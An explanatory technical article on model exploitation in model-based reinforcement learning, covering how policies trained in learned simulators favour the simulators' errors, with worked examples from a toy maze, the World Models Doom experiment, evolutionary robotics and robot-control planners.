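# How Policies Exploit Errors in Their Own Learned Simulators

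## What does it mean for a policy to exploit its own simulator?

Model exploitation is a failure in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. It can arise when the agent practises in a simulator learned from data instead of written by a programmer. Such a simulator always has some errors, and optimisation tends to favour behaviour whose reward the simulator overestimates. That behaviour then fails in the real environment.

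Researchers train policies in learned simulators to reduce the amount of real experience needed. Janner (2020), in *Model-based reinforcement learning*, divides the field by how a system makes its decisions. A model-based system uses a predictive model of the world to work out what would follow from each possible action. A model-free system learns directly which actions lead to reward, without predicting their outcomes. Model-free methods need a great deal of experience, which is easy to collect in a video game but hard to collect on a robot that wears out. A learned simulator turns a small amount of real experience into a large amount of imagined experience, but some of the imagined experience is false.

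### A maze and its learned copy

A maze with three rows and four columns is enough to show the problem. S marks the start, G the goal, # a wall, and a dot an open cell.

```
S . # G
. . # .
. . . .
```

The *state* is the cell the agent occupies. The *actions* are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall or off the edge leaves the agent where it was. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other move gives 0. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Here it could be a list of nine arrows, but in larger problems it is usually a neural network.

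The *return* is the total reward of a run, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

With γ = 0.9, reaching the goal on the n-th move earns 0.9 to the power n − 1. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter much, which here is 10. If the environment involves chance, a policy's return means its average return over many runs. The states, actions, transition rules, starting point, rewards and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process, the standard formal setting for such problems.

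The shortest real route takes seven moves: two down, three right, two up. It earns 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, which is the most any policy can earn in this maze.

Now let the agent wander for a while and log each move as a triple of cell, action and next cell. A *dynamics model* is a function fitted to that log so as to predict the next state from the current state and action. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, give the usual objective, the one-step prediction loss:

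$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| \hat{f}_{\phi}(s_i, a_i) - s'_i \right\|^2$$

Here N is the number of moves in the log, and in the i-th move, action aᵢ took the agent from state sᵢ to state s′ᵢ. Training adjusts the parameters φ of the model f̂ to minimize L. In the maze, the loss is the average squared distance between the cell the model predicts and the cell where the agent landed. Each prediction starts from a real, logged state and covers one step.

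Suppose the agent never pressed right from the second cell of the top row. The log then contains no collision with the upper wall cell, and a network fitted to the other moves may well predict that pressing right there moves the agent one cell to the right, as it usually does elsewhere. If it does, the model treats that wall cell as open floor. The agent can take four actions from each of nine cells, so the model has 36 real transitions to predict. It gets 35 of them right, and its loss on the log can be zero.

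An agent can use such a model in two ways. One is to plan at decision time by searching through sequences of actions inside the model, carrying out the first action of the best sequence, observing the resulting state, and searching again. Engineers call this model predictive control. The other way is to train a policy on *imagined rollouts*, runs in which the model supplies the states, until the policy's imagined return stops rising. Dyna, an architecture Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, takes the second approach. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024) describe it as supplementing real experience with simulated experience. The review *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats a planner as an implicit policy, so a policy exploiting its model can refer to either approach.

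Both methods go through the wall. In the model, pressing right three times reaches the goal, and no other route comes close.

| Policy | Imagined return | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| Always press right | 0.81 | 0 |
| Go round by the bottom row | 0.53 | 0.53 |

In the real maze, the first policy moves one cell and then pushes against the wall forever. Constant replanning does not help if the model stays fixed. From the cell beside the wall, the model still predicts that the goal is two moves away, so every new search returns the same useless action.

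Logging the collision and refitting the model would help, and many systems do work in such rounds. In a maze, the agent only has to bump into a wall once, but a walking robot may have to fall. An agent that has to learn from a fixed dataset can't correct its model this way because it can't collect new data.

### Overstated returns and reversed rankings

In that table, the chosen policy's imagined return was far above its real return, and the model ranked the two policies in the wrong order. People use "exploitation" for either error.

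Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, describe the failure in the first way, as a policy using inaccurate transitions to reach "artificially high predicted returns". They illustrate this with two maze routes that have the same step counts as here, three through a wall and seven around it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) bases a formal definition on the second way, in which a model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment.

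A model can overestimate every policy's return and still rank the policies correctly. Suppose the model now has the wall right, but the real goal cell is a slow lift. Once the agent steps in, three more time steps pass before the reward arrives, whatever the agent does. The model omits the lift and gives the reward immediately, so every policy's real return is γ³, or about 0.73, times its imagined return. The seven-move route has an imagined return of 0.53 and a real return of 0.39, while a nine-move route has an imagined return of 0.43 and a real return of 0.31. Multiplying every return by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the agent still picks the best route. Anyone relying on the 0.53 estimate would get less than they expected, but a better model would not have led them to a better policy.

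Conversely, a model can rank routes wrongly without overstating any return. Suppose we remove the lift, put a small prize of 0.2 in the bottom-left corner, and end the run there as well as at the goal. Suppose also that the model mistakes the gap in the bottom row for a wall. The corner is two moves away and worth 0.18, both in the model and in reality. The route to the goal, which can avoid the corner, is worth 0.53 in reality but 0 in the model, so the agent goes to the corner.

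A pessimistic error makes the agent miss an opportunity, which is hardly exploitation in the ordinary sense. Rhodes (2020), in *RL*, a university lecture on planning, distinguishes optimistic models from pessimistic ones. The distinction matters in practice because an optimistic error draws the agent to where it will get data that reveals the error, while a pessimistic error keeps the agent away, so it may never get the data that would correct the model.

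The first sense is much easier to measure, since it requires only the predicted and actual returns of one policy. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which presents a planning method, compares the two on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task of swinging up a two-link pendulum. Over ten test episodes for each of three training runs, it finds the differences "quite small" and concludes that the policy may not exploit the model. This is fair evidence against overstatement on that task, but weaker evidence about ranking, because a model can be accurate about the chosen policy while badly underestimating a better one, causing the optimiser to discard it.

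### What exploitation is not

Every learned model makes prediction errors, and most of them are harmless. If the maze model mistook the cell below the start for a wall, the agent would go right first and then down, still reaching the goal in seven moves. Errors can also make a policy look worse than it is. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the model's returns tended to underestimate the real ones across the test environments, so the policy was not benefiting from the model's errors.

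A behaviour counts as exploitation only if optimisation favoured it because of the model's error. By that standard, one example in *RENEW* looks misplaced. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped under its chassis and drove on, and they place this case at the serious end of the scale. The wrong model did terrible harm, but nothing in their account suggests that an optimiser had come to favour driving on because the model overrated it.

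The optimiser's selection also separates exploitation from ordinary overfitting. Kurutach and colleagues grant that exploitation can count as a form of overfitting, but say that the standard remedies, such as testing on held-out data, are not enough. Held-out data from the same wandering agent would contain no push against the upper wall cell either. The maze model would therefore pass the test, and the optimiser would then send the agent straight to that untested transition.

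*Compounding error* is a separate problem that needs no optimiser. When a model runs for many steps, it takes its own predictions as input, and small mistakes grow. The robotics review *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) discusses this separately from exploitation, noting that a model may be accurate one step ahead and still drift over a long plan. Janner and colleagues give an example of drift without exploitation. They recorded 450 steps of a simulated one-legged robot hopping, then replayed the same actions in their learned model 1,000 times. The predictions spread out and the hops lost their regular rhythm, yet the trained policy's returns in the model and in the real environment stayed highly correlated. The maze shows exploitation without drift, since a single wrong transition makes the policy fail completely. In practice the two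 often occur together, because a long rollout has more places where a favourable mistake can occur.

Simulators that people wrote by hand can also have bugs. *World Models* (David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, 2018), which trained an agent inside a learned copy of the game Doom, starts from the familiar case of players who find a glitch that gives unlimited lives. If the game is itself the task, points from a glitch are real points, even though the designer may dislike them, because the game defines the return. A learned copy of a game can contain exploits that the actual game lacks, and the agent can't use those to earn points in the actual game.

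The distinction is less clear when a hand-written simulator stands in for something else, typically a physical robot. Roboticists call the mismatch between the two the sim-to-real gap, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* counts it as the same failure. That seems right, because the controller benefits from physics that does not exist, and it matters little whether the error came from a programmer's shortcut or from missing data.

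Model exploitation involves no attacker, although the word "exploit" suggests one. In computer security and research on adversarial inputs, an outsider looks for inputs that will fool a system. In model exploitation, the training procedure itself pushes the policy towards the model's errors, even though the people who set it up want it to succeed. The term "adversarial policy" in *World Models* describes the policy's effect on the model. The agent needs no notion of cheating, because the optimiser compares scores and keeps the higher one.

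Last, "exploit" also has an older technical meaning in reinforcement learning. In the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, to exploit means to act as well as possible on present knowledge, and to explore means to visit unfamiliar states in order to learn more. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* defines the two terms in roughly this way. Exploitation in this sense is legitimate. The two meanings overlap when the agent's present knowledge is a flawed model, because acting as well as possible on that model leads the agent to exploit its errors.

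### Where the term comes from

Researchers described this problem well before it had its current name. In 1996 Schneider, in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, objected that the simplest way of planning with a learned model assumes the model is correct, which it often is not, especially early in learning. ("Exploiting" in that title means making good use of the uncertainty estimates.) A year later Atkeson, in *Nonparametric Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that "the planning process seeks out modeling error that reduces apparent cost".

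An early label for the problem was *model bias*. In *PILCO*, Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) use it for the built-in assumption that the learned model resembles the real environment accurately enough, and they credit the idea to three robotics papers from 1997. They object that a model's predictions are close to arbitrary far from the data, yet a method that commits to a single model treats them as certain. Model bias is a wider term than exploitation because it covers any harm from trusting the model too much, whether or not optimisation steered the policy towards the model's errors.

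The emphasis changed with deep learning. Kurutach and colleagues wrote in 2018 that policy optimisation "tends to exploit regions where insufficient data is available", and named model bias as the earlier term for the same issue. In 2019 Janner and colleagues put "model exploitation" in quotation marks and noted that several recent papers had called it a primary challenge. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a short history of the phrase, finding no single origin and concluding that it became a fixed expression after *World Models* and the 2019 paper. The reviews of 2020 and 2021 already use it in section headings.

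The same expression is still used with different meanings. The two senses above come from two 2026 papers that Logan Bhamidipaty worked on. The May paper on imperfect world models defines exploitation by reversed rankings, while *RENEW*, from July, goes back to defining it by inflated returns.

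## What happened when an agent trained inside a learned copy of Doom?

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from *World Models*, in which the agent learned to play a level of the video game Doom without practising in the game itself. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), gives more of the settings.

In the level, Take Cover, monsters at the far end of a room shoot fireballs, and the agent can move left, move right or stay put. It earns one point for every time step it survives, up to a limit of 2,100 steps, or about a minute of play. An agent solves the level if it survives an average of more than 750 steps over 100 consecutive runs. An agent that moves at random survives about 210 steps.

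### Building the copy

The researchers first had a random policy play the real game 10,000 times and recorded the frames, actions and deaths. They collected no other training data.

They then trained an image encoder, a network that compresses each 64-by-64-pixel frame into 64 numbers. These numbers are the *latent state*, written z, and a second network can roughly redraw the frame from them. The compression loses some detail, and the redrawn room sometimes has the wrong number of monsters.

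Next came the dynamics model, a recurrent network with about 1.7 million parameters. A recurrent network carries a memory, its *hidden state*, from one step to the next. From the current latent state, the action and this memory, it predicts the next latent state. Monsters fire at unpredictable moments, so the network outputs a probability distribution instead of a single guess. For each of the 64 numbers, the distribution is a mixture of five Gaussians, or bell curves:

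$$p(z') = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(z';\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

The weight πₖ is the probability of drawing from the k-th curve, which has mean μₖ and variance σₖ². Separate curves can represent separate events, such as a monster firing or not firing, whereas a single curve would blend the two.

The network also predicts the probability that the agent dies in the next frame, and the simulator ends the run if that probability exceeds 50%. Ha and Schmidhuber found this cutoff more stable than drawing the outcome at random. In principle, an agent could exploit the cutoff by keeping the predicted risk at 40% on every step. It would never die in the copy, whereas a true risk of 40% per step would kill it within ten steps more than 99% of the time. Neither version of the paper reports a policy doing this.

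Repeatedly drawing a latent state from the distribution and feeding it back into the model gives a playable simulator that needs neither the Doom program nor any images. The researchers call this simulator a dream.

The last component was the policy, called the controller. It computes a weighted sum of 1,088 inputs and converts the result into left, stay or right. An evolutionary algorithm set the weights. It kept a population of 64 controllers, scored each by its average survival time over 16 imagined runs, and generated new controllers resembling the better ones. The best controller played the real game only after this training. The most successful one survived an average of 918 steps in the copy and 1,092 in the real game, comfortably solving the level.

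### Monsters that never fired

In earlier, unsuccessful attempts, Ha and Schmidhuber noticed that their agent had found a way of moving that kept the monsters in the copy from shooting any fireballs during some runs. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish, which no movement can do in the real game.

The researchers observed this by watching the agent play. They don't report how often it happened, what the policy scored in either environment, or which settings produced it. The observation shows that an optimiser can find such behaviour, but not how much the behaviour hurts performance.

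*Learning to Simulate Dynamic Environments with GameGAN* (2020) trained agents in learned copies of a second game, a simplified Pacman. One copy sometimes let the agent walk through walls, and agents trained there tended to run into them, which in the real game often led to an early death. These agents averaged 1.13 points in the real game, compared with 1.99 for agents trained in another copy, whose walls were almost always solid. The copies also differed in design, so the walls may not explain the entire gap.

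Ha and Schmidhuber offer two explanations for the vanishing fireballs. One is that the policy reached states unlike those in the training data, and the model's predictions there were wrong. This is plausible because a random player survives about 210 steps, so the recordings contain little of what happens later in a run. Imagined runs could last ten times as long.

The other explanation is that the controller has access to the model's memory. Of its 1,088 inputs, 1,024 come from the recurrent network's hidden state. In real Doom, the hidden state only summarizes what the agent has seen, while the game keeps its own record of where the monsters and fireballs are. In the copy, the hidden state serves as the game's record. It determines what will probably happen next, and the agent's actions feed back into it. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the internal memory of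 the game engine. A controller could detect early signs of a fireball in the hidden state and choose an action that makes the model less likely to produce one.

The second idea is appealing, but the paper doesn't test it. A test would involve training a controller in the copy without access to the hidden state and checking whether the trick disappeared. Exploitation in general can't require such access, since the agent in the maze went through the wall knowing only which cell it was in, but access may make some exploits much easier to find.

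### Turning up the temperature

The remedy Ha and Schmidhuber tried was to make the copy more random than the model's own predictions. They controlled the randomness with a *temperature*, τ, a device they took from *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings* (2017), which describes a network that generates drawings. Temperature changes the mixture in two ways:

$$\pi_k(\tau) = \frac{e^{\ell_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}, \qquad \sigma_k^2(\tau) = \tau\,\sigma_k^2$$

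Here ℓₖ is the network's raw score for the k-th curve. At τ = 1 the simulator draws from the distribution the model learned. Raising τ makes unlikely curves more likely and widens all of them. As τ approaches 0, the simulator always returns the most likely outcome.

Low temperatures make rare events much rarer. In a simplified model with two curves, one stands for "a fireball appears", with a 5% chance per step, and the other for "nothing happens". At τ = 1, a run of 2,100 steps would contain about 105 fireballs. At τ = 0.5, the chance per step drops to 1 in 362, or about six fireballs per run. At τ = 0.1, the chance per step is about one in six trillion. At τ = 1.15, it rises to roughly 7%.

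The researchers trained an agent at each of five temperatures and then tested each one over 100 runs of the real game. The ± figures are standard deviations between runs.

| Temperature τ | Imagined score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
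| Random policy | not given | 210 ± 108 |
| Earlier best (public leaderboard) | not given | 820 ± 58 |

In the top row, the agent gets a near-perfect imagined score without cheating, and a real score no better than random play. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at τ = 0.10 the monsters in the copy never fire, *whatever the agent does*, because the simulator can't jump to the part of the mixture where fireballs form. They call this mode collapse. Almost any policy survives to the limit, so the optimiser has little basis for choosing between them and returns a nearly arbitrary one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model trivial if every policy has the same value in it. By the paper's definition, such a model is not exploitable, because it never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

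The vanishing fireballs are exploitation in the strict sense. The copy does produce fireballs for other policies, but this agent's movements suppress them. Evolution selected those movements because the copy mispredicted their effects.

Running a random policy inside the copy would distinguish the two failures. If the random policy also survives for 2,100 steps, the copy is harmless to any policy. If it dies quickly while the trained policy survives, the trained policy has learned either to dodge or to exploit errors in the copy, and its score in the real game will show which. The table has no score for the random policy inside the copy, so we can't tell which failure produced the trained policy's 2,060 at τ = 0.50.

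The row for τ = 1.00 is a better test for exploitation because the simulator draws events at the rates the model learned. The agent's score in the simulator is still about a third higher than its score in the real game, but this might simply be because the copy is an easier game, not because the agent is exploiting its errors.

### What noise can and cannot fix

Noise should help against exploits that depend on precise control. Suppose a trick for putting out fireballs works only while the model's memory stays within a narrow range, and noise leaves it there with probability 0.99 on each step. The trick then lasts 100 steps about 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. A controller that relies on it will have a low average score over 16 runs. Ordinary dodging doesn't need such exact conditions, so noise hurts it less.

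That argument doesn't cover large, stable errors, because noise makes an exploit unreliable only if the exploit is already delicate. In the maze from the previous section, the model treats a wall as open floor. If we add noise by making every imagined move fail one time in ten, leaving the agent where it is, the route through the wall is worth 0.78 in the model and the real route 0.49, so the agent still walks into the wall.

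Too much noise also makes training harder. As the temperature rises, fireballs move more erratically, so the agent sometimes dies through bad luck. Skilful and clumsy controllers then get similar scores, which makes it hard to select the better ones. At τ = 1.30 the real score fell to 753, although the agent also played more cautiously, with much less variation between runs.

The table is weaker evidence for this remedy than it first appears. Most of the improvement, from 193 to 868, comes from raising τ to 1.00, which adds no noise beyond what the model predicts and only restores the monsters' fireballs. The evidence for *extra* noise is the step from 1.00 to 1.15, where the real score rose from 868 to 1,092. With 100 runs each, that gap is about three standard errors, too large to attribute to lucky runs. But the table seems to report one trained agent per temperature, and evolving another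 agent at the same temperature might have produced a noticeably better or worse one.

The temperature also has to be chosen, and scores from the learned copy are no guide. The imagined score falls every time τ rises, so choosing by it would pick 0.10, the setting with the worst real score in the table. The best real score came at 1.15. Although the agent trained entirely in imagination, the researchers compared settings using 500 runs of the real game. That is easy in Doom but may not be on a robot.

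The exact temperature may not matter much. *world models experiments* (2018), Ha's guide to reproducing the work, sets it to 1.25 in the released code and gives an expected average of over 900 steps in the real game for the supplied agent.

### An older experiment on a real robot

Noise was already a familiar remedy in evolutionary robotics, where researchers evolve robot controllers in simulation. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how much noise a simulator should contain. Their robot, the Khepera, was a two-wheeled cylinder less than six centimetres across, with light and infrared sensors. They wrote the simulator's equations by hand and fitted the constants to measurements, so it falls between a programmed simulator and a learned one.

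They evolved neural-network controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. For each task they did five evolutionary runs with no noise, five with the amount of noise they had measured on the robot, and five with double that amount. They then loaded the controllers onto the real robot and scored, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The averages were:

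| Noise in the simulator | Obstacle avoidance | Light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The scores are the researchers' subjective judgements on small samples, but the individual failures are instructive. One controller, trained in simulation without noise, learned to circle the room forever by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. A real robot's turns vary, so the Khepera drifted off the circuit, and because its controller ignored the sensors on one side, it hit things.

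A policy can exploit the very noise that is meant to stop it from exploiting the simulator. With double noise, one controller came to depend on the noise to move forward. When the robot faced the lamp directly, neither of its two light sensors received enough light to drive it forward. In the simulator, random fluctuations kept pushing both readings over the threshold, so the simulated robot advanced. The real robot's sensors were less noisy, so it jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp, and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

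Jakobi and colleagues concluded that the noise has to be set at the right level, which for them was the measured level. In Doom the best setting was a little above the model's own estimate. One possible reason is that the Khepera simulator was already quite accurate, whereas the Doom model had errors that realistic randomness could not represent. Earlier work from the same group had suggested adding more noise than the robot has, to blur the simulator's mistakes. Jakobi and colleagues describe their support for that idea as inconclusive.

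### Attempts to repeat the result

In the closest replication, *Dropout's Dream Land*, Wellmer and Kwok (2021) rebuilt the Take Cover experiment but state in a footnote that they could not reproduce the crucial temperature results. Without any temperature adjustment, their agent survived an average of 849 steps over 1,000 real runs, close to the 868 in the original table at τ = 1.00. The basic finding that a policy trained in the copy can play the real game therefore holds up, but there is less evidence that extra noise improves its performance. Their set-up also drew deaths at random instead of using the original's 50% cutoff, which could affect which tricks work.

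Wellmer and Kwok proposed another source of randomness. They drew on domain randomisation, a robotics technique that varies a simulator's settings, such as friction or surface textures, so that a policy must work across many versions of the task. A learned simulator has no friction setting to vary, so they used dropout, which disables a random selection of a network's units. They trained the dynamics model with dropout and kept dropout on while the controller trained inside the model, changing the disabled units at every step. The controller's score in the real game rose from 849 to 933.

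They argue that this works better than temperature in principle because it confronts the controller with a huge number of different simulators, while temperature only makes one simulator noisier. The distinction is less sharp than it sounds. If the disabled units change independently at every step, the controller effectively faces a single simulator with an extra source of randomness. When they instead kept the same units disabled for an entire run, which is closer to giving the agent a new simulator each time, the score was 786, lower than with no dropout at all. What dropout does offer is noise shaped by the network itself, and it also works with models that don't output probabilities. (Training several complete models is the more expensive alternative.)

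Wellmer and Kwok also tested adding plain random noise to the latent state at each step while the controller trained in a learned copy of a car-racing game.

| Training in the learned copy | Real score in car racing |
|---|---|
| No added noise | 388 ± 157 |
| Small random noise | 442 ± 171 |
| Large random noise | 180 ± 132 |
| Dropout that changes at every step | 610 ± 267 |

As in the Doom table, a little noise raised the score modestly and a lot lowered it sharply. Dropout did much better, even though the model trained with it was less accurate on held-out data. Wellmer and Kwok infer that dropout helped by making the simulator harder to exploit. Their inference is supported by the score of a controller trained in the same model with dropout switched off, which was −36, about as bad as random driving.

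Two other tests add less evidence. cybertronai's *world-models-vizdoom-dream*, an informal re-implementation, replaces Doom with a five-by-five grid and one falling fireball at a time. It reports that removing the noise ruins transfer to the real grid, but gives no figures for that comparison. With noise, agents trained in the copy survived between 25 and 51 steps across five repetitions, compared with an average of 23 for random play and 57 for agents trained on the real grid. Such a wide spread under identical settings is a reason to be careful with a table that has one agent per row.

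*RLFlow* (2022) varied the temperature in an unrelated task, where an agent rewrites a neural network's sequence of operations to make it run faster. On the language model BERT, real running time fell by 44% at τ = 0.1, by 55% to 58% at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5, by 41% at 2.5, and by 51% at 3.0. Moderate temperatures did best here too, but probably for another reason. A low temperature produced wildly inflated imagined scores in Doom, but in *RLFlow* the imagined improvement was always far below the real one, at only about 7% at the lowest temperature and 10% at the highest, so the noise had no inflated scores to bring down.

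## What has the failure looked like in robot control?

Roboticists encountered this problem two decades before the Doom experiment, with models fitted to a few dozen measurements. Schneider was thinking of factories, where operators running production lines cautiously means that data covers only a narrow range of conditions. A manager who wants a line to respond faster therefore needs a model of conditions that nobody has recorded.

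### A cart, a pole and fifty measurements

Schneider tested a simulated cart with a pole hinged on top. The controller had to push the cart left or right to reach a target as quickly as possible without dropping the pole. Schneider first fitted a linear model to 20 measurements and derived a simple controller from it. This controller balanced the pole and could reach the target from 10 units away, but it crashed from farther out. Schneider then ran it from 1 unit away, with some random pushes added, to collect 50 measurements for a more flexible model, which bases each prediction mainly on the most similar stored measurements.

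A planning algorithm then divided the possible states into nearly 10,000 grid points and computed the best push for each, treating the model's predictions as exact. The resulting policy worked from 12 units away, hardly better than the linear controller, and crashed from farther out. Schneider traced the crashes to the planned path, which included pole angles and swinging speeds far from any in the data. The planner already had a million-point penalty for dropping the pole, but a harsher one would probably not have helped, because the pole presumably stayed up in the model.

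A more cautious planner used the same 50 measurements but allowed for the model's uncertainty. It averaged the cost over a range of plausible next states instead of assuming a single one. Its policy succeeded from 17 units away on the first attempt, keeping the pole within about seven degrees of vertical and overshooting the target instead of braking hard. Each run then added data, and the next policy was less cautious.

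| Controller | Measurements used | Cost from 17 units away |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 | failed |
| Planner that treats the model as exact | 50 | failed |
| Cautious planner, first run | 50 | 12,393 |
| Cautious planner, second run | 221 | 7,114 |
| Cautious planner, third run | 272 | 6,270 |

With 50 measurements, the two planners had the same data and model, so the difference in outcome comes from how much each relied on the model's predictions. But this is one simulated task with one run per row. Schneider also doesn't give the cost the overconfident planner expected, so we can't tell how much it overestimated its performance.

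### A robot arm that needed to doubt its model

Atkeson had a similar problem with a physical robot, a seven-jointed hydraulic arm that had to swing up a pendulum hanging from its hand and balance it. The robot first copied a human demonstration, but the pendulum didn't get even halfway up. Atkeson fitted a model to data from the robot's attempts and used a planner to look for a better motion.

A planner that obeyed the model exactly did not work at all. Atkeson replaced it with one that could depart from the model at a price:

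$$C_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \left[ C(x_k, u_k) + \lambda \left| x_{k+1} - f(x_k, u_k) \right|^2 \right]$$

Here C is the ordinary cost of being in state xₖ and giving command uₖ, and f is the model's prediction of the next state. The number λ sets how heavily the planner penalizes motions that contradict the model. With this planner the robot succeeded on its third attempt, and any λ from 100 to 100,000 worked about equally well. Learning failed at λ = 0, where the model had no influence, and the planner also failed when λ was too high.

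Atkeson's remark that planning seeks out modelling error came from this experience. Atkeson added that some planners rely on the model's derivatives, which estimate how a small change in the command would change the result, and that derivatives magnify any noise in the model.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of exploitation, however. The strict planner also needed a starting motion that obeyed the model, which was hard to find, and its simulated motions often diverged numerically. The successful planner's cost function also penalised departures from the human demonstration, which probably kept its plans close to physically possible motions.

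### Many models fit the same data

In discussing model bias, Deisenroth and Rasmussen cite Schneider's warning and Atkeson and Santamaría's *A Comparison of Direct and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (1997), which compares learning with and without a model. Deisenroth and Rasmussen object to relying on a single model because many different functions fit a small set of measurements.

Suppose a push of 1 moves a cart 1 centimetre and a push of 2 moves it 2 centimetres. A straight line fits both measurements and predicts that a push of 10 will move the cart 10 centimetres. But the measurements would be the same if the motor reached its limit at a push of 3, and a push of 10 would then move the cart only 3 centimetres. A planner that used the straight line to move this cart 10 centimetres would choose a push of 10 and fall 7 centimetres short.

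Deisenroth and Rasmussen thought model bias was worst with little data and no prior knowledge of the task. Their method, PILCO, plans using a distribution over all plausible dynamics functions. It learned to swing up and balance a real pendulum on a cart from 17.5 seconds of experience.

### Swimming faster only in the model

Kurutach and colleagues found that policies still exploited errors in their learned simulators when those simulators were deep networks trained on thousands of measurements, and that such flexible models made the problem much worse.

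They worked in MuJoCo, a physics simulator with hand-written equations, which played the part of the real environment. Their six tasks included a hopper, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The clearest result comes from Swimmer, a chain of jointed links that propels itself through a fluid. Its reward at each step is its forward speed v minus a charge for effort, where a is the vector of commands to the joints:

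$$r_t = v_t - 0.005 \, \lVert a_t \rVert^2$$

Each round of training starts with the policy acting in MuJoCo for 3,000 steps, enough for 15 Swimmer runs of 200 steps each. Kurutach and colleagues add these steps to the data from earlier rounds and train the dynamics model, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. They hold back a third of the data to decide when to stop training it. The policy, a much smaller network, is then trained inside the model. Each policy update uses 50,000 imagined steps, nearly 17 times the number of real steps collected in that round. When the policy stops improving in the model, a new round begins.

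"Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization" (ME-TRPO) trains a policy using several learned models. To show what happens with only one, the paper plots the policy's return on the Swimmer task both in a single learned model and in the MuJoCo simulator. By the end of policy training in each round, the return had risen in the model and fallen in MuJoCo.

On Swimmer, the same updates raised the policy's return in the model and lowered its real return, so the policy ended each round worse than it began. If the policy had only been learning slowly, both returns would have stayed flat or crept upwards, and more training would have done no harm. A model that was simply inaccurate might have shown a gap between the two returns from the start, but the gap would have had no particular reason to widen as the policy trained. The Swimmer result counts as exploitation in both senses because the model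 overestimated the policy's return and also ranked the later policy above the earlier one, when the earlier one was actually better.

Kurutach and colleagues supplied the reward formula and had the network learn only the motion, so the false reward most likely came from predicted speeds that the swimmer could not reach in MuJoCo. They don't describe how the imagined swimmer moved. They plot predicted and real returns only for Swimmer, but write that high predicted returns often went with low real ones.

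### Moving an object without touching it

Planners fail in the same way, and *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models* (Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) describes the false motion. The paper studies trajectory optimisation, which searches directly for a good sequence of actions, without a trained policy. A simulated arm with two joints, moving in a plane, had to reach a target position in one task and push a cylinder to a target position in another.

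For the pushing task, Mishra and colleagues recorded 5,000 runs of 100 steps in which the arm moved under smooth, random torques (turning forces at the joints). They trained several dynamics models on the recordings. Because the models are neural networks, an optimiser can calculate how a small change in each torque would change the predicted reward, and adjust the whole sequence of torques accordingly. The researchers used this method to plan for 100 random targets per task and model, then carried out each plan without correcting it along the way.

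With conventional models, which predict one step at a time, the pushing plans relied on impossible events. The cylinder moved without anything touching it, or the arm passed through the cylinder. The planned torques also jumped sharply, unlike the smooth torques in the recordings.

This could not be detected from the predicted rewards alone, because the optimiser found plans with similar predicted rewards under every model. With the conventional models, the real rewards were very different from the predictions. The discrepancies were smaller with Mishra and colleagues' own model, which predicts ten steps at once. Predicted and real rewards matched most closely when they added a second network that restricted the planner to torque sequences like the recorded ones. This supports their explanation that the optimiser had been using torques for which the model was not valid.

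Some of the discrepancy would probably have appeared without any optimisation, since collisions are hard to predict and the arm could not correct its course. But an object that moves by itself makes a pushing task easier, which suggests that the optimisation may have exploited the model's error.

A model's average accuracy was also a poor guide to how useful it was for control. Mishra and colleagues trained reaching policies in versions of the task with noisy sensors or delayed actions. A recurrent network's predictions were only slightly less accurate than those of their own model, but the policy trained in it was substantially worse.

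Policies can exploit a learned model even when training does not follow gradients, the calculated effects of small changes in the actions, through it. Kurutach and colleagues' Swimmer policy did so, and the evolutionary algorithm in the Doom experiment used no gradients at all. Gradients may still make the problem worse, because an optimiser that follows them through the model depends on the model's derivatives, which nobody trained to be correct. Kurutach and colleagues got better policies from a single model when they used it only to generate imagined runs, without following gradients through it. However, gradients also tend to vanish or explode over long runs, which could explain much of that improvement.

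Reports from physical robots are less specific. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) discuss visual foresight, in which a robot learns to predict its own camera images, then searches for actions predicted to end in an image close to a picture of the goal. They write that the planner can exploit inaccuracies in the model and the reward function, making performance inconsistent. The method still works well enough that robots have used it to put an apple on a plate and fold a pair of shorts.

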